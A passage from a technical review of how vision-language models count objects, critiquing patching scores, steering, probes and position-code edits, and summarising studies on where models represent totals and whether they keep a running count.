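| After a patch that transfers the number | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| After a patch that only disrupts the answer | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The successful patch scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.55 - 0.05) + (0.80 - 0.20)\big] = 0.55,$$

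and the disruptive one scores $\tfrac{1}{2}[0 + 0.60] = 0.30$, although "5" is no more likely than before. Hasani and colleagues treat a score near zero as the level of chance, but an edit that merely destroys the original answer can score up to half of that answer's initial probability.

This happened in one of their own tests on lists of words, where the text model Qwen2.5 scored 0.23 even though the predicted answer had an average probability of 0.00 after the patch. The whole score came from the drop in the original answer's probability. Their appendix lists the probabilities of both answers beside many of the scores, and these probabilities are worth checking before accepting a moderate score as support for a hypothesis.

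Interchange intervention accuracy considers only the predicted answer. In its original form it is the share of $K$ trials in which the patched model gives the answer $y^*_k$ that the hypothesis predicts. Cui, Prakash and colleagues use the average probability of that answer instead:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\text{int},k} = y^*_k\big], \qquad \text{IIA}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{\text{int}}(y^*_k)$$

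The two measures can differ widely. If the predicted answer gets a probability of 0.4 in every trial and no other answer gets more than 0.3, the first measure is 1 and the second is 0.4. If another answer gets 0.5 in every trial, the first drops to 0 and the second is still 0.4.

### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to an activation with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

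$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The direction can come from a probe's weights or from a difference between average activations. Hasani and colleagues average the activations of items in each position and subtract one average from another. Adding the sixth-position average minus the third-position average to the activation of the third apple in a list should make the model treat that apple as the sixth. A shift of the expected size shows that adding this direction is sufficient to move the count, but not that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

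A large enough push in almost any direction can change a model's answer, so researchers also need to test random directions. Cui, Prakash and colleagues took photographs on which the models had got a spatial relation wrong and added their probes' directions to all the image tokens. This corrected 54.5 percent of the errors in Qwen2-VL-2B and 40.2 percent in Gemma-3-4B, while random directions corrected 13.1 and 9.6 percent. The researchers chose the strength separately for each photograph, which gave them several chances to correct each wrong answer. The random directions give a rough estimate of how many corrections can happen without information about order, and the probes' directions corrected far more.

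### Removing or mirroring a position code

To test whether a model needs its encoder's column code, a researcher can leave the pixels unchanged and give every patch the same column number or, if the encoder uses learned position embeddings, average them across each row. If left–right accuracy then falls to about 50 percent, the column code was necessary for those answers. But accuracy alone does not show how the model answers without the code. When Cui and colleagues removed it from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model answered "left" to 99.2 percent of the questions. Since "left" was correct for 47.8 percent of them, its accuracy was close to chance.

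A position-only counterfactual replaces an image patch's position code with a different valid one. In an image $W$ patches wide, the patch in column $c$ gets the code of column $W - 1 - c$, while its pixels stay where they are. The researcher knows in advance what the new code should be, because the same piece of the picture would have that code in the mirrored photograph. If the model now gives the answer it gives for the mirrored photograph, changing the position codes was enough to change the answer.

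The simplest measure is how often the two answers agree. It can mislead when a model has a favourite answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to the original and the mirrored photograph on 46.0 percent of left–right questions, mostly "left" both times, so even an edit with no effect would reach 46.0 percent agreement. Cui and colleagues therefore also use only the questions that the model answers correctly both before and after a real flip. Let $a_k(x)$ be the model's answer to question $k$ for image $x$, and $y_k$ and $\bar{y}_k$ the correct answers for the original and flipped images. Then

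$$G = \{k : a_k(x_k) = y_k \ \text{and}\ a_k(\text{flip}(x_k)) = \bar{y}_k\}$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} \mathbf{1}\big[a_k(\text{edit}(x_k)) \neq a_k(x_k)\big]$$

Of 383 left–right questions, 186 qualify for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 327 for the 7B version. The flip rate therefore describes cases where the model already follows the picture, and does little to explain why it fails on the others.

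Mirroring the encoder's column code also differs from mirroring the photograph, because the pixels inside each patch keep their orientation. Flipping a photograph doesn't change the number of objects in it, so counting is a useful check on the edit. On 788 counting questions, flipping the photograph left the accuracy of both Qwen2.5-VL models unchanged, whereas mirroring the column code lowered it by 15.6 points in the 3B model and 18.3 in the 7B model. The edit must have damaged something besides left and right, so a wrong total after it is not evidence that the model counts in a particular order.

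### When there are only two options

Suppose an edit leaves a model unable to tell left from right. If the model then picks randomly between "left" and "right", about half of its answers will differ from its original ones, and each of these will look like a reversal. If it always answers "left", every original "right" answer will flip and no original "left" answer will. Calculating the flip rate separately for original "left" and "right" answers reveals this second case.

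Adding answer options reveals guessing. If the options are "left", "right", "on" and "under", a random change from "left" lands on "right" only one time in three. If nearly all the changed answers go to the opposite side, guessing is not a plausible explanation, and the edit has changed the object's position in the model's representation.

An off-axis test changes the column codes and checks the model's answers about up and down. If those answers stay the same, the edit has not damaged the whole image. But it may have made the columns meaningless instead of mirroring them, so Cui and colleagues also assigned the column codes at random. A random permutation reverses any two objects in different columns half the time, so a model that follows their order should change half its answers. A model that guesses between two options would also change half. They therefore located the objects and compared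 permutations that reversed their order with permutations that kept it. Both kinds changed answers, but the reversing ones did so more often. This suggests that the model partly follows the order of the column codes, and that shuffling them also disrupts its answers.

A random permutation also separates neighbouring columns, while a mirror or a half-grid shift keeps most of them next to each other. The shift moves every column code by half the width and wraps around at the edge. The table shows where a cup and a plate end up in an image with 16 columns, numbered from 0, when the cup starts in column 2.

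| Edit | Plate starts in column 5 | Plate starts in column 13 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cup 2, plate 5 | Cup 2, plate 13 |
| Mirror | Cup 13, plate 10: order reversed | Cup 13, plate 2: order reversed |
| Half-grid shift | Cup 10, plate 13: order kept | Cup 10, plate 5: order reversed |

If the model compares the two objects, the shift should change its answer only in the right-hand column. If it checks only which half of the picture the cup is in, the shift should change both answers, as the mirror does. The researcher therefore has to know where the objects were to interpret the shift's effect, because a high flip rate averaged over all pictures is not by itself evidence of disruption or of order.

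### Ordinal place and location

When a model processes an image row by row, later objects lie lower on average. This gives a probe an easy way to recognise the "third object" without any representation of order. Suppose three small objects have independent random heights, with $u = 0$ at the top of the image and $u = 1$ at the bottom. Ignoring ties within a row, the object at height $u$ is first with probability $(1-u)^2$, second with probability $2u(1-u)$ and third with probability $u^2$. The best guess is "first" in the top third of the image, "second" in the middle third and "third" in the bottom third. Its accuracy is

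$$2\int_0^{1/3}(1-u)^2\,du + \int_{1/3}^{2/3}2u(1-u)\,du = \frac{51}{81} \approx 0.63.$$

A probe that used only height would therefore be right 63 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A linear probe can draw these two boundaries.

When the layout is fixed, an object's ordinal place can't be separated from its location. In the synthetic images of Cui, Prakash and colleagues, the third square in a horizontal row is always also the rightmost. Their probe also assigned ordinal places to empty background patches, in strips that lined up with the objects. Empty patches have no ordinal place, so the probe was probably using location at least partly. The same problem affects patching and steering. Hasani and colleagues found that the region of the last object, typically at the lower right, most often carried the total. Likewise, the difference between the average for "fifth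 objects" and the average for "second objects" can reflect a lower position in the image as well as a higher number.

The remedy is to hold one quantity fixed while another changes. In the 4 by 4 grid, the object of interest stays in cell 10.

| Occupied cells | Ordinal place of the object in cell 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 13, 14 | 1 | 3 |
| 4, 10, 13 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, 10 | 2 | 2 |

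Across the first three layouts, the ordinal place changes while the location and total stay the same. The second and fourth layouts differ in total but not in ordinal place. A researcher should also vary the sizes of the objects, since three objects usually cover more pixels than two. Pang and colleagues addressed a related problem by adding white stones, up to 30 more or fewer than the black ones, so that the number of occupied points did not reveal the answer.

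### Shuffled tokens and an unchanged total

Shuffling the image tokens is a weak test of whether a model keeps a running count, because the total is the same in every order. The answer can stay correct after a shuffle whether the model adds one at each successive object or gathers all the evidence at the end. If the answer changes, the reason may just be that the shuffle produced an arrangement absent from the model's training data.

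The two explanations imply different counts at the individual objects. In the 4 by 4 example, the running counts at A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3. Reversing the whole sequence puts C at place 5, B at 11 and A at 12. If the language model builds the running count from the sequence, the count should now be 1 at C, 2 at B and 3 at A. If the latent count at A is still 1, either it came from the encoder with the token, or the language model computed it from position ids that moved with the tokens. Repeating the test with the ids fixed to the places instead of the tokens can distinguish these two cases.

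## Where the total number of objects is represented

A VLM could form the total in the patch vectors that the encoder produces, in the image tokens as the language model processes them, or in the tokens after the image. When the answer is wrong, the model may never have formed the total, or a later stage may have lost it. Researchers can study this without knowing the order in which the model counts, by changing the number of objects in an image and tracing the resulting difference through the layers.

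### From the image tokens to the end of the prompt

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues examined that difference, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers. Their images show 1 to 10 black dots on a white canvas of 336 by 336 pixels. Each dot is centred in its own 28 by 28 pixel cell, the area one image token covers in this model, so each dot falls entirely within its own token. The model still counted correctly in only 76.1 percent of these images, although 96.2 percent of its answers were within one of the true number.

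For the interchange patching experiment, they made 100 matched pairs of images. One image might show three dots and its partner five, with the layout otherwise unchanged. They copied states from the model's run on the second image into its run on the first, one group of tokens and one layer at a time, and measured how often the answer changed to the second image's number.

Replacing all the image tokens had a strong, steady effect before about layer 15, after which the effect dropped sharply. Meanwhile, the effect of replacing the last prompt token, a marker that opens the model's reply, grew and peaked at layer 23. Replacing the words of the question or the system prompt had almost no effect. Che and colleagues conclude that the count information passes from the image tokens to the last prompt token in layers 15 to 22.

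Che and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which got only 24.1 percent of the dot pictures right, the image tokens also lost their influence, but the last prompt token did not take over. They suspect that this route never fully developed during LLaVA's training.

The early part of this result is weak evidence about where the total is represented, because replacing all the image tokens also replaces any separate traces of the dots that later layers could still add up. The late part is more informative because, by layer 23, a single vector after the image largely determines the answer, so the model must have combined the evidence from the separate dots by then.

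Che and colleagues used a logit lens to find the layers at which the number appears as a word. The method multiplies an intermediate layer's state by the matrix that normally converts the last layer's state into a score for every word. The correct number began to appear among the ten highest-scoring words between layers 19 and 26, became prominent from layer 23, and ranked first at layers 27 and 28. A logit lens can miss a number encoded in some other form, so the model may represent the total before layer 19.

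### The attention heads involved

Each of the 28 layers has 28 attention heads. Che and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time and measured how much this shifted the scores of the two competing answers. The shift exceeded 0.05 for 43 of the 784 heads, or 5.5 percent.

They then built a tool called HeadLens to identify what a head contributes. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$. HeadLens keeps the output of head $i$ and sets the others to zero, which gives a vector $\tilde{h}_i$, and converts this into a probability for every word:

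$$p_i = \text{softmax}\big(U\,T(\tilde{h}_i W_O) + c\big)$$

Here $U$ and $c$ are the model's own output matrix and offset, and $T$ is a trained conversion from the layer's format to the final layer's. The table lists five of the most important heads.

| Head | Importance | Attention on image tokens | True number is the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.801 | 3.4% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.716 | 31.4% | 77% |
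| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.521 | 93.7% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.393 | 90.3% | 0% |
| Layer 19, head 23 | 0.154 | 53.5% | 14% |

Che and colleagues name four types of attention head. Visual grounding heads, most of them in layer 1, attend to the objects and yield words for colours and shapes. Cross-modal routing heads, mainly in layers 18 to 24, take information from the image tokens and pass it on. Counting aggregation heads come later, attend mostly to text, and yield number words that usually match the final answer. There are two awareness heads. One yields "1" whenever the image contains any object, and the other's output includes words for "difficult" and "impossible" when there are many dots.

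The boundary between routing and aggregation isn't sharp. The researchers give head 23 of layer 19 as an example of a routing head, but in the case they illustrate, its top word is already the Chinese for "three". An older method, AttentionLens, also picks out heads 24 to 26 of layer 26, but it makes many other heads look nearly as informative. It trains a separate decoder for each head to imitate the model's final answer, and this decoder can find a number that the head never passes on.

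### Training on dots and polygons

*Counting Circuits* also describes an attempt to strengthen these heads. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,000 synthetic images of dots and coloured polygons, with 1 to 10 objects in each. In selected layers, they penalised attention that fell outside the objects. They also scaled the attention scores in the counting heads to make their attention more concentrated. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they added these steps one at a time and tested the model after each on SynReal, a set of 180 AI-generated photorealistic pictures, and on PixMo-Count, an existing counting benchmark.

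| Training | SynReal | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.48% | 58.79% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.78% | 61.67% |
| Fine-tuning and attention penalty | 82.34% | 63.32% |
| All three steps | 84.83% | 64.15% |

The average gain is 8.36 points, and more than half of it comes from ordinary fine-tuning. The targeted steps helped further. This fits the researchers' account of the heads but doesn't strongly confirm it, since 11 points on SynReal amount to about 20 pictures. With all three steps, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 58.75 to 66.98 percent on PixMo-Count, while LLaVA-1.5-7B rose only from 31.88 to 32.64 percent.

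Some of the improvement carried over to numbers outside the training range. Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on pictures with at most 10 dots, went from 35.0 to 48.2 percent on pictures with 11 to 20 dots and from 10.4 to 18.3 percent on those with 21 to 30. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also gained 1.54 points on average over three general tests of visual reasoning. Training the same model to name colours and shapes lowered that average by 0.3 points, so fine-tuning on simple pictures isn't enough to produce the gain. Che and colleagues attribute the gain to shared heads, since over a third of the heads critical for counting are also critical for reasoning-heavy tasks.

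### Numbers that are readable early in the encoder

Patching experiments place the decisive step in the middle of the language model, but probes can decode the number much earlier. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 10,800 synthetic images of apples, butterflies and human figures. The images show 12 numbers of objects between 1 and 100, under six conditions that control for size, spacing, texture, shape and colour. The models chose from a list of answers, and guessing would be correct about 8 percent of the time.

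LLaVA-OneVision-7B, InternVL3-8B, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL scored between 71 and 84 percent. The other three models, InternVL3-1B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and CLIP, scored between 16 and 27 percent. The choice of model explained far more of the variation in accuracy than the condition did (partial $\omega^2$ of 0.325 against 0.005).

Fu and colleagues then trained a linear classifier at every layer to predict the number from the average of all patch vectors. In both groups of models, the number was readable early in the encoder and at its end. The groups diverged in the later layers of the language model, where the weaker models lost the number before the output. The researchers conclude that the differences between models arise mainly in the language model.

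InternVL3-1B and InternVL3-8B both use an InternViT encoder, but the first has a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and the second has one with 7 billion. InternVL3-1B scored 15.6 percent and InternVL3-8B scored 77.2 percent. This suggests that the difference may come from the language model, but the developers train the encoder and language model jointly, so the two encoders may also differ.

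Fu and colleagues also tested how the language models represent written numbers. They ran each model on the sentence "The number is n." for every $n$ from 1 to 100 and checked whether the states at layer 12 fell in numerical order along their main direction of variation. The rank correlation averaged 0.92 in the stronger group and 0.64 in the weaker one. But InternVL3-1B, which counted objects least accurately, reached 0.81, well above LLaVA-1.5-7B's 0.49, so representing written numbers in order is evidently not enough for counting objects.

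The early encoder result is less surprising than it looks, because averaging already does most of the counting. Suppose an image has $T$ patches, of which $N$ each contain one object and have the vector $\mathbf{a}$, while the empty ones have the vector $\mathbf{b}$. The average is

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \frac{N\mathbf{a} + (T-N)\mathbf{b}}{T} = \mathbf{b} + \frac{N}{T}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}).$$

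As $N$ grows, the average moves along a straight line, so a linear probe can read $N$ from it at any layer where objects and background differ at all, even if no patch contains the total. The probes' training images made this even easier because their dots had a constant size. More dots always covered more of the canvas, so a probe could succeed by measuring the coloured area. The benchmark also has a condition that keeps the total area constant, which would be a harder test for the probes.

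Averaging only the image tokens that cover objects avoids the problem. Che and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the number of objects from this average. If every object token had the same vector $\mathbf{a}$, the average would be $\mathbf{a}$ for any number of objects, and the network could only guess. Accuracy was low in the early layers but rose steeply between layers 15 and 23, so the object tokens in those layers evidently contain some information about how many objects there are. By those layers, however, replacing the image tokens has less and less effect on the answer, so the model may not use some of this information.

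### Readable counts behind wrong answers

In *ResVision* (2026), the AllSpark Team found that a linear classifier could identify the number of objects from the encoder's output even in images that the model miscounted. They tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on strips that were 10 image tokens across and contained between 6 and 20 objects. For each of seven numbers, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's complete output for 45 strips and tested it on 15 others. The classifier was right on every test strip. The VLM was right on 93.3 to 100 percent of the strips with 6 or 8 objects, 26.7 percent of those with 10, and none of those with more.

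The collapse occurs at one object per token, plausibly because no empty token then separates neighbouring objects, so the language model can no longer separate them. The classifier can succeed without separating objects because it has a weight for every component of every token, which lets it add up evidence from the whole strip, and it only has to distinguish seven densities. Its perfect score shows that the encoder preserves the differences between these strips, but is weak evidence that the encoder represents their totals.

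Pang and colleagues deliberately produced a similar gap in the small model they trained on Go boards. They taught its language part to count characters in text up to 99, then taught the whole model to count stones up to 49. The model had therefore learned the number words for 50 to 99 but had never seen boards with that many stones. It counted correctly within both trained ranges but was wrong on every board with 50 or more stones, although the probe could still pick out each stone. Its wrong answers clustered at 49, at small numbers such as 5 and 6, and at an empty reply.

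The best evidence that this model represents a total comes from a comparison task. Pang and colleagues trained it to classify whether the number of stones on a board matched the number of characters in a list, again using at most 49 stones. Its accuracy stayed above 70 percent for 50 to 99 stones, where chance is 50 percent, and fell to chance beyond 99. The model cannot make this comparison from one stone at a time, so it must combine the stones into some overall quantity. That quantity could be approximate, since many unequal pairs can be told apart without exact counts.

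They then tested Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. Its counting accuracy fell sharply above five stones and approached zero at 15, while its accuracy at counting characters in text stayed above 50 percent. Probes identified the stones with 99.4 percent accuracy at the end of the encoder and over 99 percent in the first 40 layers of the language model, after which accuracy declined slightly. Pang and colleagues infer that the model represents the total but fails to output it. But these probes, like those on the small model, detect individual stones, not the total.

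Their explanation, the fractured magnitude hypothesis, is that VLMs develop separate representations of number for images and for text, and that these remain unconnected where training supplied no matching pairs. As evidence, they report that the small model relied on entirely different attention heads for the two tasks in 73.6 percent of cases. But according to their appendix, the model's language part has two layers with two heads each. If each task depended on one head chosen at random from the four, the heads would differ 75 percent of the time.

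In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) probed a single vector, the state of the last text token, which avoided the problem of adding up tokens. They used InternVL2 with 1 and 4 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion, on four synthetic sets of 1,170 images with 1 to 9 objects. They trained one probe to predict the true number of objects and another to predict the model's own answer.

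All but one type of probe identified the true number with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, above 80 percent, even for InternVL2-1B, which answered correctly for only 24 to 30 percent of the images. The exception, a probe that fits the numbers to one evenly spaced line, did worse, especially in later layers. Probes could also read the true number at earlier layers than they could read the model's answer.

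To compare the two kinds of probe, El-Shangiti and colleagues took the main directions in each one's weights, collected them in matrices $U_{\text{true}}$ and $U_{\text{out}}$, and calculated

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\!\left(U_{\text{true}}^\top U_{\text{out}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the product and $k$ is the number of directions. The result is 1 if both probes use the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. It was close to 0 for the nonlinear probes and higher, but still limited, for the linear ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the true count and the eventual answer lie along different directions.

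Such a separation could explain why a model can represent a count but fail to output it. If a vector $\mathbf{v}$ in the last layer is perpendicular to every row of the output matrix $U$, then $U(\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{v}) = U\mathbf{h}$, so adding $\mathbf{v}$ to the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ changes no word's score. A probe could read a count stored along $\mathbf{v}$, but the model's answer wouldn't depend on it. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) describes a bottleneck of this kind in transformers that count items in text.

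However, low alignment is hard to interpret by itself. In a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and two nonlinear probes trained on the same labels from different random starts might also end up with different directions. Comparing two such probes would show how much misalignment to expect from the random starts alone.

### A second attempt at the answer

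Earlier attempts to improve counting by redistributing attention, such as *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), brought gains that El-Shangiti and colleagues call modest. They instead train a detector on the last text token's state to estimate the probability that the model's answer is wrong. If that probability is at least one half, they show the model its answer, tell it "That's definitely wrong", and ask again. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average. The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B on images of mixed colours and shapes, the set used in the table below.

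| Model | First answer | Ask again about every image | Ask again about a random selection | Ask again when the detector fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.50% | 23.50% | 23.97% | 31.80% |
| InternVL2-4B | 34.62% | 50.85% | 45.73% | 50.21% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.51% | 71.51% | 71.69% | 72.04% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.34% | 84.33% | 80.31% | 83.76% |

In the headline case, asking again about every image did slightly better than using the detector, so most of the 15.6 points come from the second attempt, not from information the detector extracted from the model's state. The detector mattered more for InternVL2-1B, which got worse when asked again about every image.

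The second attempts are also weak evidence that the models had the correct count available. On these images, InternVL2-1B corrected only 8 to 10 percent of the wrong answers that the detectors caught, less than the 12.5 percent expected from picking at random among the eight remaining numbers. InternVL2-4B corrected 26 to 28 percent, which is better than chance but leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

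The detector doesn't need a correct count either. El-Shangiti and colleagues warn that detectors trained on the vision encoder probably just recognise crowded images, where the models make mistakes more often. A detector trained on the language model's states could do the same.

### The argument that counting fails at readout

Pang and colleagues and El-Shangiti and colleagues both defend a version of the claim that VLMs often have the right number and fail to express it. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

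1. The encoder's output contains enough information to determine the number of objects.
2. The language model carries this information to the token that produces the answer.
3. There the information takes the form of a total, and not merely of traces of separate objects.
4. This total is correct on images that the model miscounts.
5. The model would answer these images correctly if its last layers converted the total into the right number word.

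If all five hold, the failure lies in the readout, the conversion of an internal number into a word.

The first premise has the most support but contributes least to the argument. According to Che and colleagues, a linear probe can exceed 99 percent on simple synthetic pictures before the VLM has processed them. They raise this against Alghisi and colleagues (2025), who traced counting errors to the mapping in the last layer, but it applies to any probe of the encoder on such pictures. Patching supports the second premise well, at least for dot pictures and for the three models in which the last prompt token takes over.

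The third and fourth premises rest mainly on El-Shangiti and colleagues' probes of the last text token, because there the model itself has gathered the evidence into one vector. But attention is a weighted average, so if the last token attends evenly to the whole image, it receives roughly the vector $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ from the formula above, in which $N$ appears only as a density. The objects in these datasets have a fixed size, so density corresponds closely to number, and the probe can learn to convert one to the other from its 936 labelled training images. The VLM may never have learned this conversion. If it hasn't, the last token contains only a quantity from which the total could be calculated, and whether we call the missing calculation "readout" or "counting" is partly a choice of words.

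An evenly spaced line doesn't fit the later layers, which is some evidence against a pure density, because a pure density would lie on one. Other evidence suggests that the model represents a rough quantity. Che and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image and asked whether it contained $K$ objects, for each $K$ from 0 to 100. The model said yes to a narrow range of numbers for simple scenes and to a wide, unstable range for difficult ones. In a two-dimensional map of its states, pictures with one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those with more dots increasingly overlapped. A model with such an imprecise internal quantity would miscount larger groups even with a perfect readout.

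### Whether the model uses the count that a probe finds

One objection to the fifth premise is that a supervised probe may calculate a count that the model never uses. Only interventions can answer this objection. In Pang and colleagues' masking test, each hidden stone lowered the small model's answer by one, although with five hidden stones the drop was exact in only about three quarters of the trials. The test used only boards with at most 49 stones, where the model counts correctly, so it shows what the model uses when counting works, but the readout argument is about cases where counting fails.

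The steering experiment by El-Shangiti and colleagues does address wrong answers. They ran it on one model, InternVL2-1B. If $\mathbf{w}_y$ is the probe's weight vector for the true number $y$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\hat{y}}$ the one for the model's answer $\hat{y}$, they changed the state of the last prompt token to

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\text{RMS}(\mathbf{h})\,\frac{\mathbf{w}_y - \mathbf{w}_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_y - \mathbf{w}_{\hat{y}} \rVert},$$

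where $\text{RMS}(\mathbf{h})$ is the typical size of the state's components and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On images with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27 to about 46 percent at a moderate strength. On two of the other sets it rose by 6 to 8 points. Random directions had little effect at low strengths and lowered accuracy at higher ones, and even the probe's direction did harm when the push was too strong.

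This answers part of the objection. The layers after the intervention respond to the probe's directions as expected, so those directions are not just artifacts of the probe. But the formula includes the true number. If an image shows five objects and the model outputs "three", the researchers add a push from "three" towards "five", so they supply the missing information. The same push would presumably work on a model that did not represent the correct total.

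Two changes would make the experiment more informative. Pushing towards a wrong number would show whether the model outputs any number it is pushed towards. Replacing the true number in the formula with the probe's prediction for each new image would make the model's state the only source of the count. If accuracy then rose by a similar amount, that would be good evidence that InternVL2-1B's state contained a more accurate count than its answer.

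## Whether the model keeps a running count along the scan

If a VLM adds one at each object as it goes through the image tokens, its states at successive objects should contain successive numbers. Hasani and colleagues looked for these numbers with a tool they call CountScope, after finding the logit lens and a trained variant of it too noisy. Their image experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, are the most direct evidence so far that a VLM keeps a running count.

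### How CountScope works

CountScope moves part of the model's state from one prompt into another and lets the model itself read it:

1. Run the model on a source image, for example one with five squares, and save the activations of one object at every layer.
2. Prepare a simple target prompt, consisting of an image with a placeholder object and a question about how many objects there are.
3. Run the model on the target prompt, but overwrite the placeholder's activations with the saved ones.
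4. Record the probability that the model gives to each number.

The activation's latent count is the number the model answers after the transplant. The target prompt shows one object, so an activation that encodes only the presence of a square should give "one". If the model answers "three", the activation must have contained more information. An answer of "one" is less informative because the presence of a square is enough to explain it.

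Unlike a linear probe, CountScope needs no labelled training data, so it can't learn a conversion that the model lacks. But the model still processes the transplanted state before it answers. If the state records only that the object was near the bottom of its image, and the model treats this as a sign of many objects, CountScope would return a high number even though the state contains no count.

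The source images show one to nine geometric shapes at random places on a plain background. Hasani and colleagues matched the shapes to the model's patch size so that no shape spanned several patches. When all the shapes were identical, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 31 to 44 percent of the totals right, depending on the wording and placement of the question. InternVL3.5, the second VLM they studied, got 56 to 94 percent right. All these percentages are multiples of 1/36, so the test set was probably small.

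### The number at each object

Hasani and colleagues numbered the objects in each image in scan order and applied CountScope to each object. The table gives the average probability of each number for images of identical shapes.

| Number read | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | **0.51** | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Two | 0.41 | **0.63** | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
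| Three | 0.07 | 0.26 | **0.71** | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Four | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.19 | **0.34** | 0.12 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.49 | **0.76** |

The correct number is the most likely one for every object except the fourth, for which "five" is more likely than "four". The probability-weighted averages are about 1.6, 2.3, 3.2, 4.3 and 4.5 from the first object to the fifth, so the latent count rises along the scan. The first object almost never yields "four" or "five", so the objects don't all contain the total.

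Most of the wrong counts at the first four objects are too high by one. This could come from the encoder, since a pure running count in the language model would not reflect later objects.

Lists of words give a much clearer result. For a list that repeats one word, the text model Qwen2.5 assigned a probability of 1.00 to the correct number at each of the first five words and 0.84 at the ninth. When all the words were different, the probability at the ninth word fell to 0.12. The comparison favours text, though, because the question came before the lists, so the model's state at every word could already reflect the task.

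Hasani and colleagues also tried photographs with repeated objects from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Their supplement gives an average probability of 0.38 for the correct number and 0.15 for each of the others.

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct number | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Most likely number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
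| Average number | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The numbers still rise, but by less than half a unit per object, and they are now too low for the later objects instead of too high, so they are a count only in a loose sense. In the six example photographs that Hasani and colleagues show, the latent counts follow the objects from left to right and top to bottom.

### Counts in the empty background

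Some of the count information in a picture is in the background patches. Hasani and colleagues moved either the object patches or the background patches into CountScope and recorded the probability of the correct total.

| Image size in patches | Object patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 by 6 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

In the larger images, the background is more likely than the objects to give the correct total. These images have far more background, with 95 empty patches in a 10 by 10 image of five objects. In the 3 by 3 images, the comparison depends on the number of objects. With one object, the background gives the correct total with a probability of 0.50 and the object with 0.43. With five, the probability is 0.33 for the background and 0.39 for the objects.

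These results are compatible with a running count, which should have a value at empty tokens too. They would also fit an encoder that worked out the total and spread it over the image, because Hasani and colleagues recorded only the probability of the total here. Reading single empty tokens between the objects would better distinguish the two explanations, because a partial count would differ from the total there.

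Exchanging activations in only four neighbouring layers at a time showed that the background was more informative in the early layers and the objects in the deeper ones. The encoder may leave number-related information in the background, which the language model later gathers at the objects, but comparing average probabilities can't confirm that the information moves this way.

### Continuing the count of another image

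Being able to read a number from an object's activations doesn't show that the model uses that number to count the next object. To test whether it does, Hasani and colleagues replaced the activations of the first $k$ objects in a target image with those of the last $k$ objects in a source image. The model then recomputed the states of all later tokens.

If the model adds up objects at the end, this swap should change nothing, because the target image has as many objects as before. If it keeps a running count, it should carry on from the source image's number, and the final answer should be

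$$\tilde{r} = N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k.$$

With five objects in the source, four in the target and $k = 2$, the target's first two objects contain "four" and "five" after the swap. If the model keeps a running count, the remaining two should become "six" and "seven". Hasani and colleagues report that the first object after the swapped ones contains $N_{\text{source}} + 1$ instead of $k + 1$.

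A second test puts the source's last $k$ objects in place of the target's last $k$. In the same example, the target's objects then contain 1, 2, 4 and 5. Hasani and colleagues propose that the model answers with the highest latent count anywhere in the image:

$$\tilde{r} = \max(N_{\text{source}},\ N_{\text{target}} - k)$$

If the source has three objects, the target has six and $k = 1$, the target's objects contain the counts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3. The expected answer is five, although the image still contains six objects.

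Together, the tests can distinguish three accounts of counting. The table applies them to a source with five objects, a target with four, and $k = 2$.

| How the model counts | Answer after replacing the first two | Answer after replacing the last two |
|---|---|---|
| It adds one for each object at the end | 4 | 4 |
| Each object arrives with a fixed number, and the answer is the highest | 5 | 5 |
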